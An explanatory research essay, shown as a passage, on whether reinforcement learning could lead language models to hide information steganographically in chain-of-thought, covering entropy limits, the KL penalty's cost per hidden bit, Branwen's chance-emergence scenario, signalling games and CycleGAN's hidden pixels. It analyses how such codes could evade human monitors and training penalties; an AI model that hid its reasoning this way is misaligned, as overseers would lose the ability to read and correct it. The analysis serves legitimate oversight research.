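Cai and colleagues extended the range of ordinary mathematics problems that their models could solve. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to identify problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the weaker model trained on the solutions before undergoing reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times, with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Of 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, although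 the totals imply that the trained models failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

This is good evidence that a limit found in ordinary training is not a fixed property of the model. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning finds new things unaided, because the teacher supplied the missing ideas. The equivalent for steganography would be showing the model a few examples of a code.

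### A few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a trained model's tokens produce its better results. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each token unless the two models disagreed about the most likely next one, in which case the trained model's choice was used.

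This happened at about 4% of positions. The base model alone got 10.0% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the mixture, so the few tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The timing of the later choices also mattered, since accuracy dropped to 4.5% when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule.

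The mixture found at least one right answer to each of 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements in those successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. So training acts through small choices among plausible words, and those choices have large effects on what follows, which is the sort of channel a hidden code would need.

But it is not a code. The mixture opened all 1,920 of its answers with "Alright", so the word carried no information about the problem. Where the trained model wrote "Wait", a check sometimes followed, as a reader would expect. The experiment did not test whether the other replacements carried information beyond their plain meaning.

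With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5%, the trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The trained model's narrow range therefore understates how useful its choices are. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not prove that training created new lines of reasoning, because the mixture combines two models and no finite number of attempts can cover everything a model might write.

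### Small models and frontier training

These experiments all used open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs were short. The run in the table above produced about 460,000 rollouts, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts had only a 37% chance of appearing at all. None of the studies compares a frontier model with its base model. Outsiders would need access to both, and the leading companies rarely release the base model.

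Frontier training probably reaches further, because more rollouts give more chances to sample rare outputs, and a stronger base model gets more hard problems partly right, which gives training more to reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that how much the limit matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. Their result is best read as applying to the training methods and open models of 2025, not as a limit on today's largest systems.

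### What the dispute means for a code

Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve, so it can miss a code. If a model learned the code that uses "so" for even subtotals and "thus" for odd ones, the base model might have written any of the texts it produced. Only the match between word and number would be new, and the pass@k curve could stay the same. This also weakens Yue and colleagues' explanation as applied to steganography, because coded text does not have to be the kind of nonsense that training removes.

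Both sides of the dispute would accept that reinforcement learning could develop a code from habits the model already has, because even the strictest view of its limits allows it to amplify existing behavior. For example, a base model might tend to open with "Let's see" when a problem looks hard and "We have" when it looks easy. The opening already carries a little information about how the model has classified the problem. If later steps do better when they depend on the opening, training could strengthen that link until the two phrases worked as a crude signal.

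An arbitrary code is much harder for reinforcement learning to find. Nothing in human writing connects particular bland sentences with particular election years, and Roger and Greenblatt needed 2,000 worked examples to teach their model such a code. If a message takes 20 choices between two equally likely words, a rollout will match a given code by luck about once in a million times, the same rate as in the calculation above. Wang and colleagues' route to new skills doesn't help, because it requires the separate parts to earn reward, and a mark earns none if nothing decodes it. A model that has to discover such a code is in the same position as Qu's two failed models, or a worse one, since those models had already learned both operations.

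Pretraining does give steganography some starting probability, though, beyond the nonzero probability that language models assign to any text. The web text that developers use for pretraining now includes histories of secret writing, acrostic puzzles, and papers and forum posts about whether language models might hide their reasoning. A model pretrained on this text can probably explain steganography and might occasionally attempt it in a rollout. But most of the text describes hidden messages, and very little of it shows anyone using them to work something out, so a model could know what an acrostic is and still never use one to keep track of a subtotal.

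## How much text can hide and what hiding costs in training

A model can hide a message only where it could have written something else. Entropy measures this freedom in bits, so it limits the size of the message a text can hide.

### Entropy

If the options at some point in a text have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the choice is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.08 bits. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the entropy at each token, averaged over the texts the model might write. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that token entropy is also the number of bits a compression program built on the model would need to store the text. Low entropy means the model's probabilities predict its own writing well, which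 doesn't make the writing correct.

Let M be the hidden message and Y the text. The information that the text gives about the message is

I(M;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|M)

where H(Y|M) is the entropy that remains in the text for someone who knows the message. This can't be less than zero, so a text can never carry more than H(Y). A writer could raise H(Y) by using unusual words, but those words would then turn up more often than they do in ordinary text. A code that leaves the statistics of the text unchanged has to fit within the entropy of ordinary text.

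Roger and Greenblatt measured this entropy for Llama-2-7B-chat, a small Meta model from 2023. On AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions, the average answer had about 783 bits of entropy in roughly 1,274 characters. On a set of mathematics questions, the average answer had 521 bits in roughly 807 characters. Both come to a little over 0.6 bits per character, so the mathematics answers were shorter but no more predictable per character.

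At the usual eight bits per character, 783 bits can encode about 98 characters. But a message as predictable to the model as its own answers would compress to about 0.6 bits per character, so in principle an answer could hide another answer of the same length. Roger and Greenblatt's election code, with its 18 introductory sentences, uses at most 4.2 bits.

Reaching the limit would be much harder. It counts every choice the model makes, including which example to give or which argument to put first, so a code that reached it would dictate all of the model's content. Several of the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built by hand used messages of only 4 to 30 bits. They estimated capacity from how often the reader recovered the whole message, so a 30-bit message recovered one time in ten counted as about 2.5 bits. When another model reworded the answers before the reader decoded them, fewer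 than about 3 bits per kilobyte usually survived, compared with a theoretical limit of around 615.

### Statistical invisibility

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden reads a letter and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary letters, P, or from the distribution of letters with messages in them, S. Cachin measured how secure the code is by the divergence between the two:

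D(P‖S) = Σ P(y) × log₂ [P(y) / S(y)]

If the divergence is zero, the code is perfectly secure, and reading the letter doesn't help the warden detect it. If the divergence is ε bits and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the warden misses a coded letter with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1. But over n independent letters, the best test can reduce the chance of missing the code to roughly 2^(−nε), or about one in a thousand after 100 letters with the same ε.

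The definition of secure steganography depends on what ordinary messages look like. Cachin noted that an encrypted message would be perfectly secure if the prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow that. With language models, it is often unclear what counts as ordinary. Anwar and colleagues point out that a sample of innocent chains of thought is useful only if someone already knows they are innocent.

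Training with a KL penalty avoids this difficulty because the developer chooses the reference model and can compute the probability it gives to every token.

### The price of a hidden bit

The KL penalty uses the same kind of divergence as Cachin, but averages over what the policy writes instead of over ordinary text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers introduced it to stop models from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. For each token, a common estimate of the penalty is

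β × (ln π − ln q)

where π is the policy's probability for the token, q is the reference model's, and β is the weight that the developer gives to the penalty. Natural logarithms measure information in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Suppose M is some fact about the problem, such as whether a subtotal is even, and the reference model's wording does not depend on it. Write π(y|m) for the policy's probability of text y when M = m, and π̄(y) for its average over all values of M. The logarithm in the penalty splits into two parts:

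ln [π(y|m) / q(y)] = ln [π(y|m) / π̄(y)] + ln [π̄(y) / q(y)]

Averaged over messages and texts, the first part is exactly I(M;Y), the information that the text carries about M. The second is the divergence between the average policy and the reference model. So

average KL(π given M ‖ q) = I(M;Y) + KL(π̄ ‖ q)

The last term is never negative, so hiding n bits requires a KL divergence of at least n × ln 2 nats. An n-bit code improves the training objective only if it raises the reward by more than β × n × ln 2. The derivation does not depend on how the text encodes the message, so the same minimum applies to synonyms, punctuation and ciphers of any complexity.

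With β = 0.05, hiding one bit lowers the reward by about 0.035, and hiding 25 bits lowers it by about 0.87. If a right answer earns one point, a one-bit code has to raise the success rate by at least 3.5 percentage points to make up for the penalty. A 25-bit code has to raise it by at least 87 points, and few tasks allow a gain that large.

Roger and Greenblatt's election code falls between the two. Suppose a developer had taught it by reinforcement learning, with β = 0.05 and one point for each answer the user agreed with. If all 18 election years were equally common, the penalty for the hidden information would be 0.05 × ln 18, or 0.14. The code raised agreement by 26 percentage points, which would add 0.26 to the average reward, more than the penalty. But this assumes that the reference model already opened every answer with one of those 18 sentences. If it did so only once in a thousand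 answers, the second term would add 0.05 × ln 1,000, or 0.35, bringing the total penalty to 0.49, nearly twice the gain in reward.

A KL penalty limits how far a code can develop, but it doesn't stop a model from starting to use one, because the penalty is much weaker against partial codes. Suppose the model, in a later step, already treats "so" as a sign that the subtotal is even and "thus" as a sign that it is odd, and the reference model uses each word half the time. A policy that picks the matching word 60% of the time gets a fifth of the full code's benefit for about a thirty-fourth of its penalty. Even if the full code gained only 0.01 points, well below its penalty of 0.035, the best policy would still pick the matching word about 60% of the time.

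A policy incurs no KL penalty for information that the reference model's wording already carries. Suppose the reference model opens 60% of its answers to hard problems with "Let's see" and 60% of its answers to easy ones with "We have". A policy that always uses the matching opening diverges from it by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.69 if the reference model used both openings equally often regardless of difficulty. Stating information plainly usually adds even less divergence, since a reference model that writes out its working would have stated the subtotal anyway.

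### The dispute under Ray's post

In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Alex Ray wrote that the KL penalty would push hidden information into the "null space" of language, the choice between equivalent phrasings, where the penalty would not apply. A commenter correctly objected that the penalty applies to any departure from the reference model's probabilities, even if the meaning stays the same. Ray agreed and replied that hiding information would incur the smallest penalty where the model already has high entropy.

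Every hidden bit adds at least ln 2 nats of divergence from the reference model, unless the reference model's own wording already carries it. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives a general formula that shows why this includes bits hidden in the choice between equivalent phrasings. If you group responses by the answer they give, the total divergence is the divergence between the groups plus the average divergence within them. Changes of wording that leave the answer the same still add to the second part.

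Ray's reply was right too. Where the reference model gives two words a probability of 50% each, a one-bit code adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Where it gives them 99% and 1%, the same code adds 2.31 nats, because half the time the policy has to write a word that the reference model would almost never write. The commenter then argued that changing a text's content would add less divergence than changing its grammar, since models' predictions are nearly certain for grammar and much less certain for content. This follows from the same principle, and it suggests that a code under a KL penalty could end up in the choice of examples or the order of steps as easily as in odd punctuation.

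Ray also predicted that it would be hard to tell whether divergence came from a code or from ordinary improvement. The table compares three ways of choosing between "so" and "thus" when half the subtotals are even.

| Policy | "so" if even | "so" if odd | "so" overall | Entropy, given the problem | KL from reference | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
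| Code | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 nats | 1 |
| Habit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.69 nats | 0 |

A reader who sees the texts but not the problems would find "so" in half the texts whether or not the model was using the code. By Cachin's definition, the code is perfectly secure against this reader. Training still penalises it, because the penalty depends on how the two models' probabilities differ on the same problem, where the reference model gives "so" a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 100%.

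Cachin also gives a version of the definition that covers outside information everybody knows, such as the local weather in the prisoners' case. If the prompt counts as outside information, the code is no longer secure, because someone with both the problems and the answers could notice that "so" goes with even subtotals, although they would have to think to check.

The last two rows of the table support Ray's prediction. A model that has simply become more likely to write "so" diverges from the reference model exactly as much as one that uses the word as a code. A developer therefore can't detect a code from the total divergence, but can use it to calculate the most information a code could carry. For example, if a policy diverges from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 20 nats, so it can carry at most 29 bits beyond what the reference model's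 wording already conveys.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

If β is zero, hiding incurs no penalty and, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* observes, the base model plays no part in the training objective. Many developers of reasoning models set it to zero in 2025. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as others that omit it. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large improvements.

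Skywork, another project in the survey, tested the penalty directly and found that it held the policy so close to the reference model that scores on the AIME mathematics competition levelled off. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) lists leaving out the penalty among the choices that worked. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping it because the policy and the reference model wouldn't both fit in the memory of the project's two graphics processors.

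Others keep the penalty for some kinds of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends adding a penalty if training on human preferences collapses early. For machine translation, *Translation with Thought* (2026) got the best results with β at 0.001 or 0.005. With no penalty, the translations became shorter and less informative, while 0.02 or 0.05 constrained the model too much. The value of 0.05 in the calculations above is therefore relatively high.

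Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters, starting directly from a base model. They set β to 0.0001 in the first stage and removed the penalty in the second, because they thought it would restrict exploration unnecessarily. The minimum price of a code falls in proportion to β:

| β | 1 hidden bit | 25 hidden bits | 783 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
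| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.87 | 27 |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.017 | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.0017 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the *Ring-Zero* setting, a code that used all the entropy of an average Llama answer would incur a penalty of about a twentieth of a point. These penalties are measured after GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group. That deviation is at most 0.5 when an answer earns either one point or none, so the penalty per bit is at most half as large in original points. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which averages both the penalty and the reward term over the tokens in each answer, so the length of an answer doesn't change the penalty per bit relative to the reward.

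Tang and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. If the policy had developed a code by then, the new reference model would use it too, and the policy could keep using it without further penalty. With a fixed reference model, the policy is penalized for using the code throughout training.

Developers who publish their training methods often omit the KL penalty or set it too low to discourage a code of a few dozen bits, so it can't be relied on to prevent one. A code still has to increase reward to be worth learning. These reports don't cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

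### When outputs lose their variety

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the entropy, or variety, of a model's writing. Researchers call an extreme loss of entropy "entropy collapse". When Tang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the first stage of training on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. They also compared four training algorithms and found that the ones that learned fastest, by boosting unlikely tokens most strongly, were also the most prone to collapse.

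A model trained without a KL penalty can still have room for a code, because developers want variety for exploration and have other ways to protect it. A code depends on the same variety. If the model always writes "so", an occasional "thus" would stand out, and few training rollouts would contain one. Skywork's developers, who left out the KL penalty, found that preventing early entropy collapse was critical to good results. They sampled at a high temperature, which gives less likely tokens a better chance, and adjusted the training to keep entropy up.

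Even a large fall in entropy would leave some room for a hidden message. If the average Llama answer lost 90% of its 783 bits, the remaining 78 would be far more than the election code needs. Reasoning models also write much longer texts. In its high-effort mode, the *Ring-Zero* model averages 20,817 tokens per answer on mathematics problems, so even at 0.01 bits per token an answer would have about 208 bits of entropy.

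Developers can also easily misread a fall in entropy. They usually measure how much a model's output varies on a given problem, and by that measure the code and the habit in the table both lose one bit of entropy. Only the code uses that bit to carry a message. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare wording across problems.

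## How a code could start from chance

Prose can carry a hidden code, and many training runs penalize one only slightly. But a code is hard to start, because neither writing nor reading it earns any reward without the other. In 2023, Gwern Branwen proposed that both could arise by chance. Roger and Greenblatt cite his account and Ray's when they argue that ordinary training might encourage steganography.

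### From a lucky guess to a signal

Branwen's example is ChatGPT answering "42 × 42" for human raters who like answers to be short and correct. The model can't reliably do the whole sum in one pass, but suppose it has narrowed the answer down to two numbers. It starts with a stock phrase about being a language model and then has to pick one. His story goes like this:

1. In a network with billions of adjustable numbers, hardly any word has exactly zero effect on what follows. By accident, "a" in the opening phrase makes the model slightly more likely to give the lower number, and "an" the higher.
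2. In one rollout the model writes "a", gives the lower number, and happens to be right.
3. Training makes that rollout more probable, which strengthens both the use of "a" and the tendency to give the lower number after it.
4. This happens again and again until the word is a dependable signal. A pattern in the commas then adds a second bit, enough to tell four candidates apart, and the code keeps growing until a bland preamble holds perhaps 25 bits.

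Branwen compares the beginning of this process to a badly made dataset. If the question writers accidentally use certain words more often when the answer is "yes", a network trained on their questions will learn to treat those words as a clue. He expected some form of steganography to emerge within a few years, and argued that a code that appeared in one model could spread to others.

Lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over many problems unless "a" tends to appear when the lower number is right. So the word can help only if the model has information when it writes the word that it would otherwise lack when it answers. In Ray's version this information comes from the early clue, while in Branwen's it comes from spare computation. The network runs in full for every token, even in the middle of a stock phrase where the next word is obvious, so it could work out part of the sum there and let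 the result influence its wording.

### A model with two states

A very small model shows when this process gets going. Some hidden fact is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. The "writer" is the language model when it chooses an early word, A or B, and it knows the state. The "reader" is the same model when it answers later, and it sees only the word. The writer uses A in state 1 and B in state 2 with probability ½ + a. The reader takes A to mean state 1 and B to mean state 2 with probability ½ + b. A right answer earns one point, so the expected reward is

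(½ + a)(½ + b) + (½ − a)(½ − b) = ½ + 2ab

The first product covers the cases where the writer picks the matching word and the reader interprets it accordingly. The second covers the cases where both do the opposite, which also gives the right answer. A full code has a = b = ½, and the reverse code, with a = b = −½, works equally well.

The reward rises with a at a rate of 2b and with b at a rate of 2a, so training changes each half of the code at a speed set by the other half. If a and b are both exactly zero, neither changes. Otherwise, small training steps make the sum a + b grow exponentially while the difference between them shrinks. A bias in one half is enough to start the process, and a code fails to develop only if the biases in the two halves cancel exactly. If the sum starts out negative, the reverse code develops.

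Starting from a shared bias of 0.01, each doubling takes about the same number of training steps:

| a and b | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.02% |
| 0.02 | 50.08% |
| 0.04 | 50.32% |
| 0.08 | 51.28% |
| 0.16 | 55.12% |
| 0.32 | 70.48% |
| 0.50 | 100% |

The first three doublings add just over one percentage point, and the next two add 19. A developer watching the average reward would see a long plateau and then a sudden rise, although the code had been growing at a steady exponential rate. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes the same pattern in deep linear networks, which are simplified neural networks whose output depends on the product of the weights in successive layers. These networks also learn faster from pretrained weights than from random ones, as expected if a head start matters.

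### How many rollouts it takes to notice

The rates 2a and 2b are averages, and training sees only samples. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the average reward, ½, from each score. Near the start, a single rollout then gives an estimate of the writer's gradient that is either +1 or −1. It is +1 if the writer used the matching word and the answer was right, or used the other word and the answer was wrong. These estimates have a mean of 2b and a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging over N rollouts reduces the noise to 1/√N, so the signal equals the noise when

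N = 1/(4b²)

This comes to 2,500 rollouts for b = 0.01 and 25 for b = 0.1. Even with that many rollouts, a batch would push the writer the wrong way about one time in six. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tests several learning methods on games of this kind. One of them is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which gets 512 sampled episodes per round. With b = 0.01, a batch of 512 would push the writer the wrong way about one time in three.

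If the hidden fact affects the answer in one rollout out of ten, the signal is ten times weaker and the number of rollouts needed goes up a hundredfold, to 250,000 for b = 0.01.

Noise can also help a code to start. A right answer moves a and b in the same direction, towards whichever code that rollout fit, while a wrong answer moves them in opposite directions, so their sum doesn't change. Even if a and b both start at exactly zero, sampling will therefore soon make their sum nonzero, and the sum is the part that grows.

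Words that the model already understands have an advantage under the formula, because a tenfold larger b needs a hundredth of the rollouts. If a model has learned in pretraining that "tricky" goes with hard problems, a code built on that word starts with a much larger b than one built on "so" and "thus". Many codes might be growing at once, but the one with the largest initial bias will usually become reliable first, and once answers are reliably right, the others can't increase the reward further. Plain English has the largest initial bias of all. A reader already understands "the subtotal is even", so b is close to ½ and the signal equals the noise after a single rollout. Unless something discourages the plain statement, training should strongly favour it over a code.

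A code can also start more easily where the writing model gives two words similar probabilities. Training adjusts the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and a given change in score moves a probability p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when two words are equally likely, but about 0.01 when the model favours one of them 99 to 1, so training would change the probabilities about 25 times more slowly in the second case.

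A KL penalty is more effective at this stage than against a code with an established reader. For small biases, the writer diverges from an unbiased reference model by about 2a² nats and the reader by about 2b². If a right answer is worth g points and the penalty has weight β, a shared bias grows at a rate of 2g − 4β. With g = 1 and β = 0.05, the penalty slows the growth by only a tenth. Small biases shrink if g is less than 2β, which is 0.1 points at this β. Ring-Zero's β of 0.0001 would lower that threshold to 0.0002 points, making the penalty practically no obstacle.

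### Adding more bits

Branwen's model had only two candidates left when the code began. Suppose instead that it has K equally likely candidates, and the word tells the reader which half of them to choose from. Without a code the model is right 1/K of the time. A perfect one-bit code doubles that, which is a gain of half a point when K is 2 but less than a thousandth of a point when K is 1,024. The number of rollouts at which the signal equals the noise becomes

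N = (K − 1)/(4b²)

With b = 0.01, starting the first bit takes 7,500 rollouts for four candidates and about 2.6 million for 1,024. A 25-bit number has 33.5 million possible values, so a model with no information about which was correct would need about 840 million rollouts to start the first bit, even with b = 0.1.

Later bits are easier to find because each bit the model learns halves the remaining candidates, and so roughly halves the rollouts needed to find the next. This fits Branwen's picture of a code that develops faster as it grows, but only for problems the model can nearly solve without the code. Early bits would be easier to find if the reward gave partial credit for being close, but an outcome reward usually doesn't.

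### Lewis's signalling games

Philosophers studied nearly the same model long before language models existed. In 1969 David Lewis described a game to explain how signals could acquire meaning without the prior agreement that Simmons's prisoners needed. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a sender who observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. The signals have no meaning at the start, and both players win if the act fits the state.

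Brian Skyrms, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, asked how simple the players could be and still develop a code. In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed players that consist only of urns of coloured balls. The sender has one urn for each state, containing a ball for signal A and a ball for signal B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it, and puts it back. After a win, each adds another ball of the colour it drew to that urn. After a loss, they do nothing.

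With two equally likely states, they proved that the share of wins approaches 100% with probability 1. Each of the two possible codes emerges half the time, though different starting contents of the urns would change those odds. "Babbling", where the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, is an unstable equilibrium. When the urns treat the two states and signals alike, the formula for the chance of winning reduces to ½ + 2a², the same as in the two-state model with a = b. The proof is the best theoretical support for Branwen's story, because it shows that players with no understanding and no initial bias always arrive at a full code. However, it allows them unlimited time, and the result depends on having two equally likely states.

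Skyrms, in *Signals*, calls it "bad news" when the states are not equally likely. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that the receiver may then learn to ignore the signal and always choose the act that suits the more common state. To see why, suppose that state 1 in the two-state model occurs 60% of the time. While the word is still uninformative, the reader does best by always answering "state 1", and training immediately pushes it to do so. Seeing B should change its answer only if B makes state 2 more likely than state 1, which requires a to be more than 0.1. A bias of 0.01 is far too small, and once the reader ignores the word, the writer gets no extra reward for making it more informative. A subtotal is about equally likely to be even or odd, but many other facts that a model might pass on, such as whether its first approach contains a mistake, are less evenly split.

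Players learning a larger code can get stuck on a partial one. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), simulated urn players fail to reach the full code in about 9% of runs with three states and three signals, 21% with four of each, and 59% with eight of each. In a partial code with three states and three signals, for example, the sender might use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver then has to guess whenever it sees signal 1, and the players win two-thirds of the time.

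Signal 2 is wasted in this arrangement and could be used for state 2. But if the sender tried that, the receiver would still respond as if to state 3, and they would lose. They would also lose if the receiver changed first, because the sender has so far used signal 2 only for state 3. The players would have to change together, so they face the original problem again, now with an existing habit to overcome.

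Argiento and colleagues left open whether the urns could be stuck in such a state forever or were just learning very slowly. Hu and colleagues proved that they can be stuck forever. The chance of winning rises on average throughout learning and eventually settles, but it can settle below the maximum. Hu and colleagues give an example of a code stuck at 80% of the best possible efficiency. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes the same point about the wider research on artificial agents that learn to communicate, where there are many stable outcomes and nothing guarantees that training reaches the best one.

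Other learners can avoid the trap. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer has the sender consider signals one at a time, comparing how often it has used each one for the current state with how often it has used it for other states. This makes the sender less likely to reuse a signal that is already taken for another state. Shearer proved that this rule reaches a full code for any number of states, even if some are more common than others. Learning still takes many rounds. In one simulation with five states of unequal probability, 99.1% of runs had a success rate above 99.9% after 10 million rounds.

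A language model doesn't learn by adding balls to urns, so these failure rates don't carry over directly. But any training method that improves a writer and a reader in small steps can get stuck for the same reason. Even a partial code would hide information from people checking the text. For example, a model's wording might reveal a hidden fact 80% of the time to a reader that knew how to interpret it.

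### One network in both roles

Lewis's players learn separately, whereas a language model that reads its own text writes and reads with the same weights. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) tested how much sharing weights helps. One task was a riddle in which each day a randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. The group wins if a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, and loses if the announcement comes too soon.

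With three prisoners, networks that learned by trial and error solved the riddle within 5,000 games whether or not they shared weights, but those that shared weights solved it faster. With four prisoners, networks with separate weights did no better than prisoners who could not communicate. These networks are small and were trained with a different form of reinforcement learning from the one used on language models. But the comparison holds the task fixed, and it suggests that sharing weights can determine whether a code forms.

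Even with sharing, the two-state model needs an initial bias. If one number θ controls both halves, so that a = b = θ, the reward is ½ + 2θ² and its slope at θ = 0 is still zero. But sharing can make the two biases agree. Separate networks may start with biases towards opposite codes that partly cancel. In a single network, whatever links a fact to a word when the model writes might also link the word to the fact when it reads.

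Some associations in language models run both ways. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) told Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved owls, which raised the probability of the number 087. When they told it that it loved 087 and asked for its favourite animal, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely answers. Telling it that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Nobody designed these links. In the two-state model, the network already has sizeable values of a and b for a code that few readers would guess.

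The average link is much weaker than in these striking cases. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured both directions for 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The correlation between the two directions, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, was about 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in the 70B version. Two small Qwen models showed no positive correlation for three-digit numbers. So knowing that a network writes a certain word in a certain situation is little help in predicting how it will respond to that word later. Since the largest initial bias tends to win, a few strong pairs could matter more than the average, but someone would have to show that such pairs exist for facts that are useful in reasoning, and not just for favourite animals.

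(Zur and colleagues offered these links as the explanation for "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's preferences from unrelated data. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that the effect does not depend on them. That is a dispute about how traits pass between models, and it leaves the two-way links themselves in place.)

Because the writer and reader are the same network, the reader also has another source of information. When a language model produces a token, it can use much of its internal computation from earlier tokens as well as the words it wrote. If the writer worked out the fact in its early layers, the reader may be able to retrieve it directly, without a code. A marked word helps only with results that the writer reached in layers too late for later tokens to use. Opportunities for a self-addressed code are therefore rarer than the two-state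 model suggests. A separate copy of the model that sees only the text can't access the earlier computation, so a code would help it more.

### An image model that hid data

In at least one well-documented case, a code emerged in training without anyone asking for it, though the case involved pictures. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps to train one network to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Training rewarded the networks when the maps looked real to a third network that was learning to spot fakes, and when converting a photograph to a map and back reproduced the original.

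A map with no hidden information doesn't allow the second of these, because it leaves out details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, and so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructions were almost perfect. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

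The first network had hidden the missing details in the map as faint variations from pixel to pixel. The reconstruction failed when Chu and colleagues added noise of around 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, or saved the map as a compressed JPEG. The second network had adapted too, since smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph as training went on. The researchers suggested giving the maps an extra channel where the networks could store the details openly, which would reduce the need to hide them.

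This is steganographic messaging in the full sense. The cover image looked ordinary, training penalised it if it didn't, and the developers neither designed the code nor intended there to be one. The case shows that a code can arise without a plan, and that two networks can learn matching halves of it, one encoding and the other decoding.

But these networks had a far easier task than a language model does. A map consists of continuous pixel values, so the training algorithm could trace the error in the reconstructed photograph back through the second network to each pixel of the map, and from there into the first network. The first network could therefore learn from each example how to adjust every pixel to improve the reconstruction, without trying out different maps to see which scored well. The error also came from comparing two whole images, which gives much more information than a single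 point for a right answer.

In the two-state model, this is like being told the value of 2b instead of having to estimate it from a stream of +1s and −1s. Even a network with random weights is slightly sensitive to its input, and any such sensitivity in the reader immediately gives the writer a direction to move in.

Foerster and colleagues compared the two ways of learning on the same tasks. In one version, agents learned what to send purely by trial and error. In the other, messages were continuous numbers during training, so error signals could pass from the receiver back to the sender, and became single bits only afterwards. One task gave each of two agents a handwritten digit and let it send one bit per step, with a reward at the end for each digit that the other agent identified. The agents with direct error signals learned a binary code for the ten digits, but those that relied on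 trial and error did not. In an appendix, the researchers use a simplified game to trace this difference to the starting point. Before a code exists, the reward that follows any message averages out to zero, so the sender learns nothing from it, just as the writer in the two-state model learns nothing when b is zero. An error signal from the receiver does not average out, because it also depends on what the receiver saw and did.

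When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, error signals travel back from later tokens into the computations at earlier ones. They don't pass through the choice of word, because the model draws each token at random and nothing lies between "so" and "thus". The effect of choosing the other word can therefore be measured only when the model happens to produce a rollout that contains it and the scores can be compared.

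## When reward favours hiding over plain statement

Even after a code has emerged, it has to compete with plain English, as the commenter objected under Alex Ray's post. A model that has the answer on its first pass can state it and stop, and one that has only a relevant fact can write it down and continue from there.

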